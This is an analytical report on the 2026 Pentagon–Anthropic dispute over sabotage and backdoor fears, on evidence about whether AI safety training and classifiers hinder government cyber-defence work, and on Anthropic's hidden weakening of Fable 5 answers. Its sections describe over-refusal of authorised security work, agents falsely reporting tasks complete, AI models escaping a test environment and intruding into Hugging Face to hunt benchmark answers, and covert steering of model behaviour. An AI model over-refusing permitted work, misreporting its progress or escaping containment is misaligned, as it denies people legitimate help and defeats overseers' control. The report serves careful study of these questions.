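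The bans and designations were far more damaging. Several agencies cut off Claude within days, and one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. Anthropic still did not accept the clause. The threat may have had more effect on other companies, and Lin concluded that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic.

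The June export-control order led Anthropic to train a stricter classifier for Fable 5. A state can evidently get a guardrail changed quickly when it controls whether the product may be sold, but in that case it wanted more protection.

The Defense Production Act would have been the most direct way to compel Anthropic. The government never invoked it against the company, so no court had to decide whether the Act could be used to force Anthropic to supply Claude on those terms, or to retrain a model to refuse less. Forced retraining seems harder to justify, because Anthropic would have to make a product it does not yet offer.

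All of this happened in the open, so it is limited evidence about secret arrangements. A government that wanted guardrails loosened covertly would have little use for a social media post, but it could hint that the next contract depends on cooperation. Lin pointed out that the department could easily apply such pressure to enforce Hegseth's order to contractors, "by quietly declining" to sign new contracts with companies that ignored it.

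### The sabotage allegation

Michael set out the department's fears in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. He also wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors (concealed means of access).

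Some of this rested on a conversation during a military operation between an Anthropic executive and a software vendor that supported the operation. The executive questioned the use of Claude. It is unclear from the memorandum or the rest of the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task or objected to the task itself. Before the designation, Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop the operation.

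Anthropic answered with a sworn declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, that it has no access to a model once the department has deployed it. By his account, the model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot send a small update but has to train a complete replacement, which the department tests before approving. The department and its cloud providers run these tests without Anthropic's supervision, giving the model prompts that imitate its intended work and comparing the answers with earlier results and with human responses.

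Ramasamy works for the company that had the most to gain from this account. But the government offered nothing to contradict it, and relied on his description of the testing in its own arguments.

The allegation then changed. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the danger from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future model. They wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

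This later argument is harder to dismiss. An engineer who suspects a piece of hardware can take it apart and compare it with the design, but nobody can read a model's weights to learn what it will do in every situation. The government's lawyers argued that AI is "opaque" in this sense, so a supplier could secretly make a change that the customer would struggle to detect. The customer therefore has to trust the supplier to some extent, and the department no longer trusted Anthropic.

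At the May hearing, Katsas suggested that the concern would remain even without a kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The model is unpredictable." The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, focused more on trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that doesn't trust a model can stop buying it without labeling the supplier a security risk.

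The government's best argument is that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk, whatever the supplier intends. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes the brief in which the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made this argument. It was the only brief from an outside group to back the government in the appeals court. The argument seems right, but it also applies to every company that sells AI to the military, especially one that runs the safeguards from its own cloud.

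Lin accepted that the technology is opaque but found that this was not unique to Anthropic. She concluded that the government had no "articulable basis" for believing the company would sabotage its model. The department had been auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any. The department's conduct also contradicted its fears, since Michael thought a deal was close just after calling the company an unacceptable threat, and officials later discussed using Mythos in sensitive work.

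### How far the finding goes

Lin was judging the evidence that the government had put before her, which was thin. She wrote that many of the military's technology vendors could try to introduce unwanted functions without detection if they wanted to, but she saw no particular reason for the department to expect this from Anthropic.

The undisputed facts are much stronger evidence against remote sabotage than against a flaw built in before delivery. Lin observed that the department decides when to deploy any new version, which gives it time to inspect that version first. The inspection might miss a flaw, but the government introduced no evidence that its tests would fail.

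The appeals court majority upheld the designation because of restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude and uncertainty about how those restrictions and the contract would affect military work. It did not rely on a finding that Anthropic had secretly damaged a model or planned to.

The department's tests would probably catch a model that was bad at the work, because they use prompts that resemble the work. They could miss a flaw that appears only in response to a trigger nobody thought to try. Inspecting the weights might help, but the case produced no evidence on how well either method would find a flaw that a capable supplier had tried to hide.

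## Does safety training get in the way of government cyber work?

The contract dispute was about what the military may ask a model to do. Some security companies and military suppliers have a different complaint, which is that the models themselves refuse honest work. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's threat research group Talos, warns that increasingly restrictive models hamper the response to live attacks while adversaries work without constraints. Applied to governments, the argument goes like this:

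1. Attackers and defenders use the same words and techniques.
2. Models decide what to refuse by how closely a request resembles harmful ones.
3. They therefore refuse authorised government staff.
4. Adversaries use models without such limits.
5. The state therefore loses ground to its adversaries.

There is good evidence that public models refuse a lot of legitimate security work, but much less that these refusals leave any government worse off. This is mainly because researchers have counted refusals and rarely looked at what happened afterwards.

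### How far attack and defence overlap

A defender who finds a malicious program on a server might ask a model how the program survives a restart, and someone writing such a program might ask exactly the same thing. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) use a question like this in *Defensive Refusal Bias* to show that defenders and attackers can word a request the same way despite having different intentions.

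If an attacker and a defender send identically worded requests, a model that has only the text can't refuse the attacker without also refusing the defender. Better training doesn't help with that, so the developer needs information from outside the conversation, such as a check on who holds the account.

Most requests are easier to tell apart. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides work on a software flaw into three stages, using the example of a bug in PHP, a language that runs many websites. An analysis explains that the code handles an error badly and can write outside its allotted memory. A proof of concept makes PHP crash in a test, which proves that the bug is real. An exploit gives an attacker remote control of the server. Explaining a bug is ordinary defensive work, while taking over a server usually isn't, so most of the hard cases are proofs of concept.

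Specialists disagree about those too. Three security experts rated how close the proof of concept in each of 430 tasks came to a usable attack, on a four-point scale. Pairs of experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether the proof of concept belonged in the safer or riskier half of the scale. So even a model with an expert's judgement would sometimes refuse a request that another expert considered harmless.

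An overly permissive model also creates risk, because giving working proofs of concept to anyone would save attackers real work. Saebo and colleagues asked two models to write exploits, with and without a working proof of concept to start from. With the most advanced proofs of concept, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27, and the other's from 21 to 26.

### What sets off a refusal

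The most cited evidence comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data and testing company, analysed 2,390 prompts from the contest and three models' answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%. All three models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of what a model would refuse today.

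Prompts that contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. The paper calls the two groups "semantically equivalent", but the published rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained attack words and well over 2,000 did not, so they can't be matched pairs. The prompts with attack words may have been refused more often because their requests were riskier.

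The researchers also trained programs to predict from the prompts which ones the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a program given only whether a prompt contained attack words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the prompt's meaning scored 0.827. So the refusals depended on more than keywords, which fits the idea that the models refuse requests that resemble dangerous ones. But the result would also fit a model that identified dangerous requests perfectly, because those requests resemble one another too.

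The refusal rates for different tasks only partly fit the explanation that the models react to anything that looks like an attack. As expected, the models refused malware analysis 34.3% of the time and never refused log analysis. But they refused system hardening most often, at 43.8%, even though it means tightening a computer's settings so that it is harder to break into, which looks less like an attack than most security tasks do.

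The models refused more often when students said they were authorised or on the "blue team" (the defending side), at a rate of 21.8% against 11.6% otherwise. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models treated such claims as a trick, since attackers make them too. When the researchers rewrote the prompts without these claims, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

This second comparison is better because the tasks stayed the same, but it is small. By the same arithmetic as before, the fall amounts to roughly ten prompts. A model's answer can change from one attempt to the next, and the paper doesn't report a control in which the models were given the original prompts again. In the example the paper prints, the student wanted a tool to try default passwords on every web application on a network, and the rewritten prompt still mentioned a cybersecurity challenge. It's reasonable to conclude that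 stating one's authority wasn't a dependable way past a refusal, but it would be rash to infer that it generally backfires.

The overall refusal rate of 12.2% is probably also too high. A program detected refusals by looking for typical phrases. When three of the authors checked 200 answers by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the program had counted 50%. Those 200 answers can't be typical of the whole set, given the program's much lower overall rate, so there is no simple way to correct the 12.2%. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) calls the 12.2% "outright refusal" and says that vague answers would push it higher, but the figure already includes them.

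### How often newer public models refuse

Saebo and colleagues provide much more recent evidence, from November 2026. They tested seven closed models and three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They counted requests for analyses and milder proofs of concept as safe, and requests for stronger proofs of concept and all exploits as risky.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones too. The other two helped with some risky requests and were bad at telling mild proofs of concept from dangerous ones. The open-weight models rarely refused anything.

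Many of the refusals of safe requests look excessive by the developers' own standards. Anthropic, for example, says publicly that its generally available models can find vulnerabilities in a user's own source code and triage security alerts. Several employees of the security firm depthfirst, which has an interest in the subject, co-wrote the benchmark, but its results don't depend on the anecdotes that dominate this debate.

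The benchmark also counts refusing to write an exploit as correct. That's sensible for a public model, but a military hacking unit needs exploits, so a model with a perfect score would be useless for much of the unit's work.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) deals most directly with armed forces, though it hardly covers hacking. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions for it that soldiers might realistically ask. Across 31 public models, the share answered ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 66.7% for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. GPT-5.2 answered 4.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46.6%.

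Those rates come from questions chosen because models seemed likely to refuse them, so a commander can't use the results to estimate what share of ordinary requests will fail. The refusals mainly concern violence, terrorism and military technology, so they are weak evidence about malware analysis. The test also measures only whether a model answers, not whether the answer is right.

The authors work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, and they conclude that armed forces need more specialised ones. Some of their own results complicate this case for the company's products. EdgeRunner's 20-billion-parameter model, which the company had tuned for military work, answered 3.0% of the questions, the same as the public OpenAI model it started from. Evidently, a supplier can add military knowledge to a model without changing its willingness to answer military questions.

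### Training or filters?

People who complain about "safety training" often mean any guardrail that produces a refusal, including filters. The difference between training and filters matters to an agency because a supplier can switch off a filter for one account much more easily than it can retrain a model.

FitzGerald and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave blank replies to 12.8% of the veterans' questions. They attribute blank replies to guardrails that run alongside the model and that a supplier could presumably remove for a military customer. But most of the failures in their test were ordinary refusals, which are more likely to come from training.

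A biology study points more strongly to the filters. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design. Each set of three prompts posed the same kind of task for an ordinary human protein, one from a serious pathogen, and one from an organism or toxin in the most tightly controlled category. The rate of flat refusals ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than elsewhere, though the uncertainty is wide after accounting for the small number of models.

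Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models came with the same stated reason, and changing the general instructions at the start of the conversation affected them much less than it affected other companies' models. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute Anthropic's refusals to the route by which users reach the model, not to its weights. If they are right, an agency that reaches the same model by another route might get an answer. But the study covered biology, for which Anthropic has special classifiers, and hacking requests may not work the same way. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that refusals by its own cyber models come from the weights, since removing the filters alone barely reduced refusals of advanced requests.

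*RefusalBench* also weakens the common argument that models must over-refuse to be safe. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, but it ranked seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than its predecessors at telling them apart, and no better at catching the dangerous ones. Some refusals apparently hinder honest users without adding any protection.

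### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack.

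The team started with leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked its requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. With AI, the team did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company.

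The first disclosure didn't name the models that had refused, but a later technical report did. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". The security vendor PromptArmor quotes the technical report's explanation that the guardrails "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one".

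This is the best real example of the problem, because a legitimate defender needed help during an emergency and the models it tried first refused. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, used the incident to argue for them. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he told Fortune (2026). The company was more restrained in its written account. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

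The disclosure doesn't give the number of blocked requests, estimate how much time the team lost, or mention whether Hugging Face had applied for an approved account. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules, from about the time of the attack, blocked some security work with legitimate defensive uses by default, but let professionals apply for an adjustment. That might have solved the problem, but only if Hugging Face had obtained approval beforehand. Even a two-day wait is long during a break-in, and Forlini dates this one from 9 to 13 July.

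The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that guardrails can block defenders. The intruder was a group of OpenAI's own models, including an unreleased prototype, that had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to a hacking benchmark. Hugging Face didn't know this at first, and guessed that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an unrestricted open one. No criminal or foreign agency could have rented the prototype, so the incident provides almost no evidence about what hostile states use.

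### Are attackers really less restricted?

Campbell writes in his own article that "Attackers face no equivalent constraints." His claim has some support. The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested rarely refused, and they succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. Anyone can download such a model, and its developer can't later withdraw it or monitor how people use it.

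But defenders can download it too, as Hugging Face did. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing security companies to combine several models and host open ones themselves. This takes money and staff time, which is hard on small organisations, but it's a much smaller handicap than having no usable model.

Governments may have a harder time with this workaround than companies do. GLM-5.2 is Chinese, and so is DeepSeek R1, the public model most willing to answer the veterans' questions. An American intelligence agency would have obvious reasons to hesitate before running a Chinese model on a sensitive network, even one with no outside connection. A hostile intelligence service would have fewer scruples about which models it used. If guardrails do put states at a disadvantage, the disadvantage probably comes from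 restrictions like these on which models their staff may use, in addition to the refusals.

Attackers also use guarded models. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* describes an analysis by Cisco Talos, which also published Bianco's warning about unconstrained adversaries. Talos examined prompt logs recovered from attackers' computers and found that the attackers were using coding agents and chat models, whose guardrails often failed to stop them.

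That finding complicates the case for loosening guardrails and the case for keeping them as they are. If attackers choose models with guardrails, the guardrails have a chance to stop them, and loosening them for everyone would help some attackers. But if attackers often get through anyway while honest defenders get stuck, the guardrails work badly. The logs aren't enough to determine how much the guardrails help, because attackers who gave up or switched to another tool would be easy to miss.

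The government probably has better access to the most capable models than its adversaries do. An adversary with an open-weight model didn't have to worry about refusals, but it lacked Mythos Preview, which the NSA was reportedly using by April.

### What agencies actually run

Nearly all the evidence on refusals is about publicly available models, but some government users have Claude Gov or one of OpenAI's retrained cyber models.

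OpenAI's test of its GPT-5.6 models is the strongest evidence on both sides of this question. It shows that the standard model's safety training hinders advanced security work, and that OpenAI can remove this obstacle for customers it trusts by retraining the model. An agency that has the retrained model has little reason to complain that safety training hinders its work.

But OpenAI's standing offer to American government bodies, Daybreak Blue, does not change the standard model's training. A city's security team can probably use it to summarise alerts, but it may still refuse requests to reproduce a sophisticated attack.

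The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the D.C. Circuit's ruling suggest that official users sometimes run into these problems, but neither shows how often refusals block government cyber work.

Programmes such as Trusted Access for Cyber are a sensible answer to the identical-wording problem. The developer checks a user's authorisation and ties it to their account, rather than relying on a sentence that anyone can type. Campbell and colleagues argue for something very similar, that models should be able to take account of real, auditable authority. The remaining questions are how fast approval comes, which staff get it, and whether the permissions change what the model itself refuses.

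### Do refusals make the work worse?

A refusal may delay a skilled analyst by ten seconds or ruin an investigation. To find out which, researchers need to measure results, such as whether a team found the intruder or kept its systems running.

The student competition gave every team a score, and Campbell and colleagues wrote in their methods section that they would compare each team's refusal rate with its score. The paper never reports the result, although this comparison was the study's only measure of whether refusals did any harm. A clear correlation would have been useful but hard to interpret, because weaker teams might ask clumsier questions and get more refusals for that reason.

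David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, did measure results. They took four open-weight models and compared each with a version that other people had altered to refuse less. Each model worked as an agent, reading files and running tools by itself, on 30 small security tasks in a sealed environment. These are the shares of runs that succeeded:

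| Model | Standard version | Less-restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The less-restricted models in the two Gemma rows did better on security tasks, but that doesn't prove safety training held the standard models back. The less-restricted models also did much better on ordinary coding tasks unrelated to security, so the change affected more than how they respond to hacking requests. And the standard 31B model didn't refuse any security tasks. It typically read the right files and then failed to name the faulty piece of code.

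The other two pairs showed the opposite result, though the difference for Qwen was small enough to be due to chance. The altered Llama was bad at using its tools, and 124 of its 150 runs were tool failures. David and Gervais point out that altering a model to refuse less may change other things about it, so none of these pairs isolates the effect of safety training. They conclude that their results show no clean security-specific effect.

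That is a fair reading, but the study can't rule out an effect in stronger models. It tested small models that failed nearly all the tasks, and no version of Gemma solved any of the hardest ones. When almost every run fails for lack of skill, refusals can barely lower the success rate. For the same reason, a smaller test in which the standard 31B model failed all 50 runs, even when it was told the work was authorised, tells us little.

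Refusals could cause more harm as agents take over more security work. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent might instead skip the step and report the task as complete, leaving a computer exposed. Weidener and colleagues make a related point about automated biology, where one refusal can halt a chain of steps. These concerns are plausible, but Hugging Face's experience shows that a prepared team can switch to another model and continue.

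A government would have to weigh any such losses against what the guardrails prevent, because it has to protect hospitals and power companies as well as its own networks. OpenAI, which sells to companies and governments, acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that capabilities that help defenders can also help malicious actors. If a developer made every public model as permissive as an agency might like, it would help criminals a good deal and give the agency little that it couldn't get through an approved account.

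The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because it worried that their guardrails were too weak, Gizmodo reported. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter and told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Some NSA analysts reportedly lost access to Mythos because of the same order, so at least one reported loss of government cyber capability came from officials who thought a model's guardrails were too weak.

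## What test would show whether safety training impedes cyber work?

Safety training impedes cyber work if people would get more of that work done using a model without it. Refusal rates can't show whether this is so, because a refusal matters little if the analyst gets the answer on the second try, and not at all if the model would have failed the task anyway. A model can also refuse nothing and still do badly, as the larger standard Gemma model did in David and Gervais's tests.

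Refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompts used. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the prompts in Anthropic's test of sensitive but harmless requests, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Its safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks. An agency cannot tell from either figure how much of its own work the model would do.

Those 407 flags came from classifiers, not from the model's training. Most refusal counts combine classifier blocks with refusals the model learned in training. To show that training makes a model perform worse on cyber work, a tester has to find a loss in performance that remains when the classifiers are off.

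### Attempts and successes

It is more useful to measure the share of tasks that a model completes, which has two parts:

success rate = share of tasks attempted × success rate on those attempted

Safety training could lower the first part by making the model refuse, or the second by making it worse at the work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety-trained version of a model attempts 80% of tasks and succeeds on 60% of those, completing 48% overall. A permissive version attempts 98% and succeeds on 58% of those, completing 56.8%. On these figures, the 8.8-point gap comes from refusals rather than lower skill, because the safety-trained version completes a larger share of the tasks it attempts.

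The refusal rates in this example differ by 18 points, about twice the difference in completed work, so someone who looked only at refusals would overstate how much safety training impedes the work.

The conclusion about skill needs one more check, because the 60% and the 58% describe different sets of tasks. The permissive version's figure includes tasks that the other version refused, which may be harder. Imagine 1,000 tasks, and assume that the permissive version attempts everything the safety-trained version does, plus 180 more. It completes about 568, but it could get there in different ways:

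| | Completed, of the 800 tasks both attempt | Completed, of the 180 only the permissive version attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| Permissive, case A | 480 | 88 | 568 |
| Permissive, case B | 528 | 40 | 568 |

In case A, the two versions are equally good at the tasks they both attempt, and refusals explain the whole loss. In case B, the safety-trained version is worse at those tasks, which explains 48 of the 88 missing completions. The overall rates are the same in both cases, so a tester can tell the cases apart only by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task.

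### The full experiment

The developer would train two copies of one base model in the same way, except that only one gets safety training. Testers would then run each copy with its classifiers on and then off, which makes four versions.

This is feasible, since Anthropic already makes such pairs for outside testers.

Testers need all four versions because different guardrails can block the same request. Removing the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol barely helped with advanced requests, because its training still made it refuse nearly all of them. The filters might also have blocked the retrained model, but the published figures don't include a test of that model with the filters on.

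Classifiers can increase the number of requests that get an answer, because they may pass a request to a fallback model instead of blocking it. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1's fallback models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Testers should therefore record which model wrote each answer, or set the classifiers to block requests outright.

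The tasks should be real, authorised work. An agency could use incidents its staff have already resolved, so that testers know the right answers. It should pick them at random, so that the results reflect ordinary work. The model must also be able to do the tasks. When Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards, it chose tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest a refusal or a block rather than a lack of ability.

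Each version needs the same instructions, tools and time. Small differences in the tools can matter as much as the guardrails. In David and Gervais's study, the less-restricted version of the larger Gemma model succeeded in 5 of 50 runs when the testing program accepted only correctly formatted commands, and in 10 when it repaired some common mistakes.

Analysts rephrase a request when a model refuses it, so testers should allow every version the same number of retries. They should count a task as refused only if the model still declines after the last retry, and record how much time the retries took. Anthropic's results suggest that retries can greatly affect how many tasks get completed. It had an automated attacker attempt simple hacking tasks over as many as 400 turns, restarting whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8,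 both with their default safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. Blocks usually stopped the attacker on Fable 5 but often only delayed it on the Opus models. An ordinary analyst would give up much sooner than this attacker.

Models also sometimes stop early. In one version of ExploitBench, the testing program prompts a model to keep trying when this happens. This raised Mythos 5.1's average from 11.80 to 12.61 of the test's 16 steps, according to Anthropic. Without such a prompt, testers could mistake some early stopping for a lack of skill.

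Graders shouldn't know which version did the work. Where possible, a program should check the result, for example by testing whether a repair stops the crash. David and Gervais had AI reviewers label 120 runs without knowing which model produced them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.87 on whether a run had succeeded but only 0.35 on the finer labels for the hardest tasks. So graders are more reliable at judging whether a model failed than how it failed.

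The test has to be fairly large. Testers would need about 500 tasks per version, by the usual formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 8.8 points. Giving every version the same tasks should reduce that number.

### What each result would mean

David and Gervais set four conditions for blaming safety training for a loss specific to security work:

1. The less-restricted version completes more of the same tasks.
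2. The standard version refuses more, or leaves out more of the security steps.
3. It loses ground at steps that the security work requires, and not just through poor planning or clumsy use of tools.
4. Ordinary coding tasks show no similar gap.

The Gemma results failed the fourth condition. The conditions are good rules for the paper's question, but an agency's question is broader. If safety training made a model worse at everything, including security, the agency would lose work just as it would if only security suffered.

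With a set of ordinary coding tasks added, the experiment could come out in several ways:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| With classifiers off, the copy without safety training completes clearly more security tasks but no more ordinary ones | The claim is right: safety training impedes cyber work |
| With classifiers off, the copy without safety training completes more of both | Safety training lowers the model's general ability, which also hurts cyber work |
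| With classifiers off, both copies complete about the same number of security tasks | The claim is wrong for these tasks |
| The safety-trained copy completes many more security tasks once its classifiers are off | The classifiers are at least partly to blame |
| A permissive version does well in the test, but the agency's staff still can't get the work done | Policy is to blame: the contract, the approval process or the choice of version |

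More than one of these could be true. Testers should also decide in advance how small a gap counts as "about the same", because a small study can easily miss a real loss.

To detect the policy problem, they would have to test the accounts that staff actually use as well as the four laboratory versions.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The nearest existing comparison is between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights and therefore had the same safety training. They differ only in their deployed safeguards, so comparing them covers the half of this experiment that tests safeguards.

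In its June 2026 system card for the two models, Anthropic published cyber scores for Mythos 5 but none for Fable 5. It reasoned that the classifiers fire throughout these tests and pass the work to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 would do about as well as Opus 4.8. On that reasoning, Opus 4.8's scores can stand in for Fable 5's:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: runs that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
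| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model caused a memory-safety crash | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| ExploitBench: average steps completed, of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |

A Fable 5 user loses only 5.7 points through fallback when trying to reproduce a known flaw, but loses nearly everything when trying to get a working Firefox exploit.

The stand-in is imperfect because Fable 5 would do some of the early work before Opus 4.8 took over. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged a run after an average of 27 turns, out of a possible 300.

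*Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (VibecodedThis, 2026) reproduces a chart from Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, in which Fable 5 without fallback scores zero on Firefox, CyberGym and OSS-Fuzz. It also scores zero on CyScenarioBench, where Mythos 5 scored 38.7.

These gaps measure how much the deployed safeguards reduce performance on tasks that resemble attacks, which is largely the work they are meant to block. The gaps don't measure the effect of safety training, since both models had it. Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to 97.1% of the prompts in Anthropic's general test of harmful requests.

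Anthropic's September figures compare Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long computing tasks in areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computer-aided design. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened. paddo points out that the benchmark contains no cyber tasks, so the classifiers were interrupting work they were never meant to stop.

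He is a little too confident in arguing that the gap must be real because each score has a standard error of only about two points. If the errors are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Anthropic's explanation is still plausible because the company could see where its safeguards had intervened. The classifiers in use at launch were more precise, so they probably reduced performance less.

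In September, Anthropic again published only Mythos scores for the cyber tests, for the same reason. It did loosen one safeguard, so Fable 5.1 can look for flaws in source code, though not in compiled programs.

The figures for version 5.2 don't show whether safety training impedes cyber work. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Neither model had its safeguards on, so this compares only their skill. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1. But users may lose more capability with each remaining block, because Mythos keeps improving while Opus 4.8 is still the fallback.

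### Does safety training make models less able?

There is little direct evidence on whether safety training impedes cyber work, but Mythos's scores put an upper limit on the effect in one test. With its safety training in place, Mythos 5 wrote working exploits in 88.4% of runs on the Firefox test, so the training can't have lowered its score by more than 11.6 points. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 runs, or 98%, so its loss can't have been more than two points.

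That is good evidence that safety training doesn't have to ruin a model's hacking skills, or even make it refuse to use them. But the Firefox test gives the model a clearly defined job in a sealed environment, and an agency's requests may trigger more refusals. A drop in performance would also be easier to miss on harder tests. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 took full control of the target in 222 of 410 runs, but that score doesn't show how it would have done without safety training.

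David and Gervais come closest to testing safety training itself. In their Gemma results, the less-restricted version of the larger model named the relevant piece of code in 81% of security runs, compared with 41% for the standard version. The gap reflects the quality of the work, not refusals. Safety training might have made the standard model worse at the task, but the gap might also be a side effect of the alteration that produced the less-restricted version.

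Such alterations can also worsen a model's performance. The altered Llama model had more than three times as many tool failures as the standard one, so a comparison like this can understate how much safety training impedes cyber work as easily as overstate it.

Even when a developer retrains its own model to be more permissive, the new version may be less skilled at some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, was worse at vulnerability reports.

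## Has a deployed model been secretly made worse?

Anthropic did this for a few days at most in June 2026. It set up Fable 5, released on 9 June, to give weaker help to people building frontier models, the most advanced large language models. Anyone who read the system card closely could learn about this, but users could not tell which answers it had affected.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

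The safeguard covered requests about things like designing AI chips, training a model across many machines, and building the pipelines that feed text to a model in its first round of training. Fable 5's other special safeguards hand a flagged request to an older model and notify the user. Anthropic wrote that this one would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would keep answering, according to the original passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The company gave three examples of how it might weaken an answer:

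- Prompt modification: the company changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction the user can't see.
- Steering vectors: the company adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity while it works, which pushes the model towards or away from some behaviour.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning: the company retrains a small set of weights and leaves the rest of the model alone. It could then use the retrained weights only for flagged requests.

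Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The affected share of those organisations' own requests could be much higher. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, about 30% of their requests would get weaker help. AI developers probably use Claude much more than average, so the real share was probably lower.

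The company said it was concerned that Claude might speed up other developers who build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that a technical safeguard would avoid helping the developers most willing to break that rule.

These are reasons to limit the work, but not to hide the limit. A plausible argument for hiding it is that rivals who see a notice know to rephrase the request, but may just move on if they get a mediocre answer instead. Anthropic didn't make that argument in the passage.

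### The backlash and the reversal

Researchers began objecting within hours of the release. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that critics thought a tool should either do what its user asks or tell the user it won't.

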